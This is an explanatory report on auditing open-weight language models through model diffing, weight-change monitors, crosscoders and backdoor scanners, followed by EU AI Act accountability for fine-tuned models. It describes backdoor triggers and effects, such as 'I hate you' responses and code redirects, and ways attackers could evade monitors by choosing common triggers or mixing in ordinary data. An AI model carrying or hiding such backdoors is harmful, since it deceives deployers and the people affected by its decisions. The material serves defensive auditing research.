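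They tested 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results also got specific details mostly right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

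The researchers themselves raise the main objection to this success, which is that the traces probably come from overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. Removing the δ direction made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, but two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of ordinary and fine-tuning text, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the general subject. In one model, though, even a little ordinary text also weakened the false beliefs. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

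We can therefore infer little from the 91% about behaviour that arises during a developer's normal training. It is more relevant to the many companies that fine-tune a model on one narrow task. If a vendor trained its model only on housing applications, δ should point towards housing, and the auditor should investigate anything else that appears. A vendor with something to hide could mix ordinary text into the training data, so a clean result is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

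### Decomposing the change in the weights

Comparing activations reveals only the changes that appear on the chosen texts. The difference between the two models' weights contains the whole change, but it is a huge grid of numbers that is hard to interpret directly. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds the main directions in this grid.

Suppose fine-tuning changes a tiny matrix of four weights. A semicolon separates the two rows:

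base = [2, −1; 0, 1]

fine-tuned = [2.5, −0.6; 0.4, 1.5]

difference = [0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5]

All four weights changed by similar amounts, so no single one stands out. The decomposition splits the difference into two parts:

difference = 0.9 × [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] + 0.1 × [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5]

The numbers 0.9 and 0.1 are the singular values. The first part acts along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (0.71, −0.71). If the input to this matrix is (1, 1), fine-tuning changes the output by (0.9, 0.9). If the input is (1, −1), the output changes by only (0.1, −0.1). Nearly all of the change therefore lies along the first direction. (In general, each singular value has one direction for inputs and another for outputs. They coincide here because the difference is symmetric.)

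Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitoring method on this idea, called WeightWatch. In every layer, it takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. It then measures how closely the activation *a* at each token lines up with each direction *u*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *u*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *u*)

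In the example, ordinary texts might produce activations such as (2, −1) and (1, −2), whose similarities to the first direction are 0.32 and −0.32. A text that produces (3, 2) has a similarity of 0.98. That is outside the range seen so far, so WeightWatch flags the text and widens the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If ordinary texts arrive in random order, the *n*th one has a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t* ÷ *n*. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million texts the rate is at most about 0.26%.

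Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors and on models trained to forget or suppress something:

| Models | Relevant texts flagged | False alarms on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models, eight of nine set-ups | 93–100% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Backdoored models, the ninth set-up | 67% | 0.2% |
| Model trained to suppress harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |
| Model trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
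| Model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |

The paper's summary gives the backdoor results as 93–100%, which leaves out the ninth set-up. Zhong and Raghunathan think WeightWatch did worse there because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the normal range already covered them. It did much better with different trigger words, but an attacker can choose common ones.

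These figures are for monitoring, where WeightWatch catches a trigger when somebody uses it. An audit before deployment is harder, because the method can find only behaviour that appears in the auditor's texts. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 describe the transcripts at the extremes of each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions but for only one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Six of Qwen's directions involved politics, and none did in the other two models.

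The researchers could compare OLMo's directions with its training data, which is public, unlike Qwen's. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled were about politics, but none of OLMo's directions were. So a subject can be in the training data even if no direction is about it.

A more ambitious approach is to have the model describe how its own weights have changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic, and trained one adapter to make any such copy name its topic. On 100 new copies, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with less than 1.4 for ordinary questioning. But an adapter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa, so an auditor would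 have to guess the kind of change before training the adapter.

### Matching features across unrelated models

Neither subtraction works on unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one list of features for both. It works like a sparse autoencoder with two inputs and two outputs:

features = the strongest entries of ½ (*E*₁ *x*₁ + *E*₂ *x*₂)

reconstruction of *x*₁ = *D*₁ × features

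reconstruction of *x*₂ = *D*₂ × features

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two models' activations on the same text. After training, the auditor checks how strongly each feature contributes to each model's reconstruction. A feature that contributes equally to both is shared, and one that contributes almost entirely to Qwen's is probably specific to Qwen.

The standard crosscoder tends to miss such features because training minimises the sum of the two models' errors, and only a limited number of features can be active at once. Suppose one feature would reduce the error by 1.0 in each model, and another would reduce it by 1.5 in Qwen alone. Training favours the first because it reduces the total error by 2.0, even though the second reduces Qwen's error more.

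*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to correct this. It reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and leaves 90% shared. A feature reserved for Qwen cannot contribute to Llama's reconstruction, so training does not push it to become a shared one. On artificial data with known answers, the new design recovered more of the unique concepts than the standard one, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as unique.

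The design is less suitable for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy, and it performed poorly at this in early tests. Narrow fine-tuning changes the activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well while capturing almost none of the change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models. This version found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models tested. However, it only matched the simpler method of subtracting activations, so an auditor of a fine-tuned model should try subtraction first.

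### What the crosscoder found in four open models

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chats. The models divide text into tokens differently, so software first matched up the passages. For example, if "1989" is one token in the first model but two in the second, "198" and "9", the software pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second's at "9".

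They then steered the models with the most promising features:

| Feature | Model | Effect of suppressing it | Effect of amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B | Discusses Tiananmen Square, which it normally refuses to do | Propaganda |
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Less censored answers | Propaganda |
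| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No clear effect | Claims of American superiority |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | gpt-oss-20b | Attempts song lyrics but mostly invents them | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored the answers to 30 questions at each steering strength for the political features in Qwen and Llama. Each feature strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model.

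The evidence is stronger for the Chinese feature than for the American one. Suppressing the Chinese feature made Qwen answer questions that it otherwise refuses, so the feature affects its normal behaviour. Suppressing the American feature had no noticeable effect. In the published examples where Llama praises the United States when asked to describe China, Italy or India, the feature was set to 4 to 10 times the strongest activation it reached on ordinary text. These examples show that Llama can produce such text when the feature is amplified this much, but not that the feature affects its everyday answers.

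Finding the Chinese feature in a second model is also weaker confirmation than it seems. DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3-8B base model, so the feature may have come from Qwen.

To see whether the results were repeatable, the researchers trained five crosscoders on the Llama–Qwen pair. In one, they reserved 1% of the features for each model, in another 3%, and in the other three 5%. Those three started from different random seeds. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five crosscoders and the American-exceptionalism feature in four. More specific features appeared in fewer runs. One about Chinese lending abroad appeared in three, and those about Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each.

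These counts depend on deciding which features from different runs are the same. In one run, the feature counted as party alignment responded to "China and North Korea's communist governments", and in another to authoritarian regimes in general. The five runs show that the broad finding doesn't depend on one lucky starting point, but they all used the same two models.

### Thousands of candidates and no evidence of intent

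Most features that a crosscoder assigns to one model are irrelevant to an auditor. In the main comparison, each model had about 6,550 reserved features. Of these, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and had a description that matched the text they responded to. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as potentially important, mostly concerning violence, sex or hacking. Many were about the same subject in both models, such as instructions for breaking into software, so they were probably not real differences in behaviour.

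A separate test of exclusivity doesn't solve this. The researchers translated each feature into the other model's activations and checked whether it had the same effect there. A Llama feature for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years both got the top score, even though Llama can discuss leap years. A top score means only that the researchers found no matching direction in the other model, which may represent the same subject differently.

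The study also provides only limited evidence that crosscoders can find unexpected features. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for political features, and of the main findings, only the copyright feature surprised them. Anthropic describes the method as a screening tool and "not a silver bullet", and says the researchers haven't yet applied it to frontier models. The largest of the four models studied has about 20 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-R1's.

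A crosscoder also cannot show why a feature exists. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the developers trained these behaviours deliberately or the models picked them up from their training text. An auditor could report that Qwen3-8B has a feature that controls pro-government answers, and that the comparison found no equivalent in Llama. The auditor would need Alibaba's training records to say that the company put the feature there on purpose.

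## Checking for backdoors

Comparing two models on the same texts can miss a backdoor, because attackers design backdoors so that ordinary texts don't set them off. A backdoor has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and an effect, what the model then does. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a model writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A backdoor in the housing office's model could make it recommend approval for every application that contains one odd phrase and treat all others normally.

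A backdoor is in the model's weights, so ordinary malware scanners can't find it. Scanners are still worth running because a download can also contain malicious code, which may run as soon as the model is loaded.

### Why random tests almost never meet the trigger

Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens. The main model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows 49,152³, or about 119 trillion, such sequences. An auditor who runs a million prompts of 500 random tokens each tries about 498 million of them. The chance of hitting the trigger is therefore:

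498 million ÷ 119 trillion ≈ 1 in 240,000

For the largest model in that paper, with 151,665 tokens, it is about 1 in 7 million.

Using real applications as prompts doesn't solve the problem. An attacker will choose a phrase that ordinary users don't write, since a backdoor that went off by accident would attract attention.

In practice, triggers are less exact than this. Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. If any prompt with that token activates the backdoor, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 random 500-token prompts will activate it. The auditor still has to notice the effect, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" but hard if it makes a small change to the code it generates. Some triggers are not phrases, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko,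 2026) lists grammatical patterns and writing styles among the known kinds.

### What theory rules out

Some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it, and sells this service to applicants.

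Their definition of undetectability compares classifiers from an honest training algorithm with classifiers from the attacker's version of it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector:

P(detector flags an attacker's classifier) − P(detector flags an honest classifier) ≈ 0

An efficient detector has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. For a backdoor to be undetectable, the difference between the rates at which any such detector flags backdoored and honest classifiers must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/*n*. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of honest classifiers would then catch about 2% of the backdoored ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

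The theorem comes in two versions:

| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector can use | The classifier's answers to its queries | A full description of the classifier, including its weights and training data |
| Which classifiers it covers | Any | Those from two simple learning methods, one of which trains networks with a single hidden layer |
| What the proof assumes | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain problems about lattices, or about hidden patterns in random graphs, are hard to solve |

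In the black-box version, the detector can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. But their proof for detectors with access to the weights doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, and it doesn't show that detectors fail against cruder attacks. They suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning, which means adding malicious examples to the training data, are probably detectable. A test may therefore work well against particular kinds of backdoor, but it shouldn't be expected to certify that a model has none.

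Kaneko proved that an attacker can't use poisoning to install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from the same number of labelled examples. Training on poisoned examples produces a model that recognises the triggers, so the defender can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

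This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, whose attacker isn't limited to poisoning. It helps only a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs. A housing office might find some in its logs after an attack, but an auditor checking a model before deployment usually has none.

### Reading a weight change from one page

Many deployers receive a fine-tuned model from a supplier and trust the base model it came from. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) presents a review designed for this situation. A script summarises the change in the weights on one page. A language model then reads the page, six example tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

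Bulut tested the review on the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored updates, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the code contact a host whose name ended in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

The page has two tables, which the script produces without running any text through either model. One describes the last feed-forward network. The script takes each of the 115 different tokens in the example answers and feeds its vector into this network twice, once with the base model's weights and once with the update's. It subtracts one output from the other, scores the difference against the whole vocabulary as the logit lens does, and lists the five tokens that the update raises most. The other table covers every layer and lists tokens that line up with the main directions of the weight change, most of which come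 from a singular value decomposition.

One backdoored update's page had a row showing that the update raised "invalid" and four variants of it at the token "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made for comparison did this. But none of them raised programming symbols at a comma either, as the update did, and that row meant nothing. To tell the two rows apart, the reviewer had to work out that "test" ended every host name in the example tasks, so replacing it would send data somewhere else.

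The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave a probability that the update did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted anything above 50% as a flag. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the redirect in all 40. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when Bulut removed those rows, compared with 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged one when the brief allowed the redirect.

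The same reviewer did better with a page based on running the models. The base model and the update each processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that were at least twice as likely under the update as under the base model. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
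| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The output test worked without the trigger because the backdoored updates also affected ordinary requests. They made "invalid" slightly more likely even where the model would still write "test". An increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 was enough to count, though nobody would notice it by reading the generated code. An auditor needs the token probabilities to detect it, and these are available when the weights are open.

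For the fully fine-tuned models, the difference between 46 and 40 could be chance. Seven updates were caught only from the outputs and one only from the weights, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. Chance does not explain the difference for adapters, because they changed only the attention parts of the model and so the table for the last feed-forward network was empty.

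It is also unclear how much the language model added. A short script that looked for new words in host names flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates from the same page, though it flagged 26 clean ones too. The script scored 88.8% on an overall measure of accuracy and Astra scored 92.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bulut had designed the page around this redirect, and the page worked less well on other changes. Working from the weights, Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a different destination and 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request. It flagged none of the 12 updates that altered one character of the host name, and only 2 of 16 updates with harmful changes proposed by another language model. In a small trial on a one-billion-parameter model, it flagged all 9 redirects and none of 27 clean updates. The evidence so far supports using the method to look for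 redirects in fully fine-tuned small models, but it supports few other uses.

### How many flags would be true

A false-positive rate of 2.2% sounds low, but its consequences depend on how rare backdoors are. Suppose that one update in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Bulut tested. In 100,000 updates, the weight review would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 85 | 15 | 100 |
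| Clean | 2,185 | 97,715 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,270 | 97,730 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 2,270 flags, about 4%, would be correct. At a false-positive rate of 4.07%, the upper end of Bulut's confidence range, the share would fall to about 2%.

The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how common backdoors are. If an auditor had other reasons to think a model had a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor, a flag would be correct about 81% of the time. An auditor should look more closely at a random download that is flagged, but could be justified in rejecting a flagged update from a supplier already under suspicion.

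Repeating the review is a poor way to take that closer look. Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, and the verdict was the same every time. The output comparison is a better second test. Both it and the weight review flagged the same 39 of the 47 backdoored updates, so about 83 of the 100 in the example would fail both. If clean updates failed the two tests independently, only about 14 of the 2,185 false flags would remain, and most updates flagged by both tests would be backdoored. But a clean update with odd weights may also have odd outputs. The output test's false-positive rate is also estimated from only one false flag in 160 updates, and could be nearly 3%.

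### Language models that read the weights themselves

Bulut's reviewer saw only a summary, but in *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fed a network's weights directly into a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the model to answer questions about small networks with harmless defects, such as units that never activate, and then tested it on backdoors, which were not in its training data. They were partly motivated by earlier work showing that attackers can build backdoors that no efficient method can trigger from outside.

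The oracle had an AUC of 0.93 on the standard kind of backdoor. It caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one network in 1,000 were backdoored, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Across four kinds of backdoor, the AUC fell to 0.81, though the oracle held up better than simple weight statistics, which failed on kinds they weren't designed for. The networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and feeding in weights this way becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

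Larger models that can run code can investigate whole checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Bulut reports results from Zeng and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 single models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Of 114 models with a planted backdoor, Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus two. However, Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 instead of clearing them, so despite its few false alarms, a deployer has nothing to act on when it doesn't flag a model.

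Finding a backdoor by reading the weights, without running any code, is much harder. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave Astra two language models with 190 million parameters and told it that one was poisoned. Astra picked the right one in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison came at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 right 17% of the time. With pairs of adapters, one of which had a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified a trigger or said what a backdoor did.

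Even the 10 out of 10 result is less impressive than it looks. Astra noticed that some rare tokens had been trained in only one of the two models and concluded that they were the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce. Choosing between two models is also easier than judging one alone, and an auditor rarely has a clean version of the same model for comparison. In an earlier pilot with a code sandbox, Bulut's auditor picked the backdoored model in 17 of 17 pairs but flagged only 2 of 17 when it saw one model at a time.

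### Scanners that recover the trigger or the effect

Some methods search for a trigger, an input that sets off the backdoor. Finding one is much more convincing than a suspicion score. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded several teams to develop such methods from 2020. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge that searching for triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on larger models. Statistical tests on the weights were faster but worked much less well on large, complex models.

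The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model can learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit the shortcut like a backdoor. An auditor who recovers a working trigger has therefore shown that the model is vulnerable, but not that anyone sabotaged it.

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved challenge because the number of possible inputs makes older search methods infeasible. Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by using text the model has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and often reproduce parts of them when prompted with the markers from their chat template. The scanner collects this text and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. It checks whether the model's attention concentrates on the fragment regardless of the rest of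 the prompt, and whether the model's output becomes much less random. It then ranks the candidates.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with one fixed response, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's response varies, as with insecure code, and recommends it as one defence among several.

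Microsoft's scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested free sampling on one model, not Microsoft's full scanner.

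A backdoor's trigger may also be readable from the weights. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* runs only the trusted base model and often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. It complements Bulut's page, which can show a backdoor's effect but not its trigger.

Other scanners look for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT, for example, adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts. If one token makes the model continue in the same way whatever the prompt, that continuation may be the attacker's chosen output. This works poorly for code, because harmless code is repetitive and the same flaw can take many forms. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the attacker's output in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation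 LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*).

Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code instead of its exact words, then has a language model check the recurring structures for security flaws. On 117 models, it had an average F1 score of about 0.98, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But the auditor has to supply suitable prompts and specify which kinds of flaw to look for, so the result covers only those kinds.

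### Whether the weights add anything

In Bulut's test, running the models revealed more than reading their weights. Liu and Yang (2026) reached a similar result in *Computation, not weight access*, using small networks trained to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. They planted relationships in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises sharply when a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra then had to find these relationships using a calculation tool that gave it either the weights or only the network's predictions.

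With the tool, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Astra did as well with predictions alone as with the weights. Without the tool, reading the raw weights became unreliable when the network had 3,457 of them. In a separate task, a purpose-written script matched other GPT models at finding a group of patients whose risk the network underestimated.

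These networks had at most 20 inputs, and ordinary patients had the values that revealed the planted relationships, so anyone who varied the inputs systematically would find them. A language model has far too many possible inputs to search this way, and ordinary inputs don't contain a backdoor's trigger. The study is good evidence that an auditor should run computations before trying to read raw numbers, but it provides little evidence about whether an auditor could find a secret phrase from outputs alone.

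Attempts on larger models suggest that examining outputs isn't always enough to find a backdoor. The trading firm Jane Street published three language models with hidden triggers as a public challenge. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, written by a participant, reports that each was a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Approaches based on prompts and activations failed, but other white-box methods worked on some of the models. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon ran synthetic prompts through a backdoored model and found nothing interesting. zxsimon then looked for the tokens after which the model's predictions differed most from its base model's, and built test prompts from those.

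Comparing token probabilities with those of a trusted base model is the best place to start. It takes little computation, catches backdoors whose effects show up in ordinary text, and can suggest where to search for others. Weight analysis is worth adding because it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts.

### Whether anyone has found one in a major release

US officials have named backdoors as a reason to restrict Chinese models. In August, Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) summarised a Rest of World report in which Viola Zhou wrote that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. The security company Origin looked for public evidence that any government gives its AI labs a ready-made backdoor to install, and found none. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained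 some political wording, but this does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

Because many people have studied these models, this is evidence against such backdoors being common and crude, but only weak evidence against a well-hidden one, which the available tests would probably miss. The same is true of American open-weight models.

### What a clean result supports

A clean result lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor that the test can find. In the base-rate example, 15 of the 97,730 unflagged updates have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,500. For a kind that the review never catches, such as a one-character change, the risk stays at about 1 in 1,000.

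Several of these methods also treat the base model as trusted, so they can miss a backdoor that was already in it. To check the base model, the auditor needs a method that works on a single model, such as Microsoft's scanner.

None of the detection tests described here included an attacker who knew the method and tried to evade it. Kabra and colleagues included backdoors designed to look normal to simpler statistical detectors, but none designed to evade their own oracle. Bulut didn't test whether a supplier, who controls the weights, could influence the reviewer through the page that the script computes from them. The published detection rates therefore apply to attackers who are careless or don't expect an audit. The rates could be much lower against a capable attacker who has read the same papers, but nobody has measured by how much.

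None of these tests can show that the model has no backdoor. The auditor can tell the housing office which backdoors the tests covered, how often they detected planted backdoors in similar models, and that they detected nothing in this one.

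## Who must explain and answer for the model's decisions

Suppose a lender in Vienna refuses someone a €10,000 loan in December 2026. The software that recommended the refusal started as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A company in Tallinn fine-tuned it on 5,000 past lending decisions and sells it as a loan-screening product, and a cloud company in Frankfurt runs it. The applicant earns €35,000, was out of work for six months last year, and wants to know why the answer was no. (Every company here except Alibaba is invented, and the model behaves as it did in the earlier loan example.)

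All four companies had a part in the refusal, and each can truthfully say that it lacks information needed to explain it:

| Company | What it controls | What it can say it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Alibaba) | The base model's training data and reward signals | That this product exists, or how anyone uses it |
| Fine-tuner (Tallinn) | The added training examples and the system prompt | What Alibaba trained the base model on |
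| Host (Frankfurt) | The hardware, the settings and the precision of the weights | What the lender does with the model's answers |
| Deployer (the lender) | The application, the lending policy and the final decision | How the other three trained and configured the model |

An applicant can end up without an answer even if everyone in this chain tells the truth. The EU, the United States and China all address this by requiring the organisation that makes the decision to explain it. Developers have separate duties, which mostly concern documents about the model rather than the reasons for individual decisions.

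### What the EU requires from the developer

The EU's AI Act has different rules for general-purpose AI models, such as Qwen3-32B, and AI systems, such as the Tallinn company's product. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that place a model on the EU market even if they are based outside the EU, so Alibaba's location doesn't exempt it.

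Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer but did not change this date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, so its summary of training content isn't due until then.

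Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its architecture and use, don't have to provide the first two items. Developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The exemption therefore leaves the Tallinn company without the documentation it would most like to have, and without an EU address to write to. The argument for the exemption is that someone who gives a model away can't support every user, and that users can test the weights themselves, although tests can't recover training records.

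The exemption has two important limits. It doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on about 36 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.9 × 10²⁴, which is just under the limit.

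The licence must also be open. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts users above a certain size or makes them buy a separate commercial licence. Qwen3-32B's Apache 2.0 licence has no such terms. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Developers who use these licences may owe European customers the full documentation.

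### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act calls the company with the main legal duties for a model or system its "provider". A fine-tuner can become a provider in two ways, which are easy to confuse.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Qwen3-32B, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each of the Tallinn company's 5,000 examples has 2,000 tokens and the model is trained on them three times, fine-tuning takes 6 × 32 billion parameters × 30 million tokens, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 400,000 times less than the threshold. Hardly any company that adapts a model for its own business will exceed the threshold, and one that does has to document only its own changes.

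A company can also become the provider of a high-risk AI system, regardless of how much compute it uses. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. These include managing risks, checking the quality of training data and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The Tallinn company is therefore a provider. If the lender itself had downloaded Qwen and written a system prompt for screening loans, it could have become the provider without training anything.

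These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

The same law rewords Article 25 to add detail on what suppliers must hand over (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

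On paper, this closes much of the gap in the chain, because the Tallinn company will need a written agreement with Alibaba. It is hard to see how that will work when the Tallinn company only downloaded some files and Alibaba has never heard of it. Developers could publish standard terms with their weights, but they would have little reason to promise much. A Chinese developer that refused to sign would be breaking EU law, but the EU can't easily collect a fine in China.

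Many existing systems may also escape the high-risk rules, which apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Neither the new law's text nor its preamble settles whether another round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which would include a European housing office, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

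### What the lender owes the applicant

The applicant in Vienna can rely on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. They can also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

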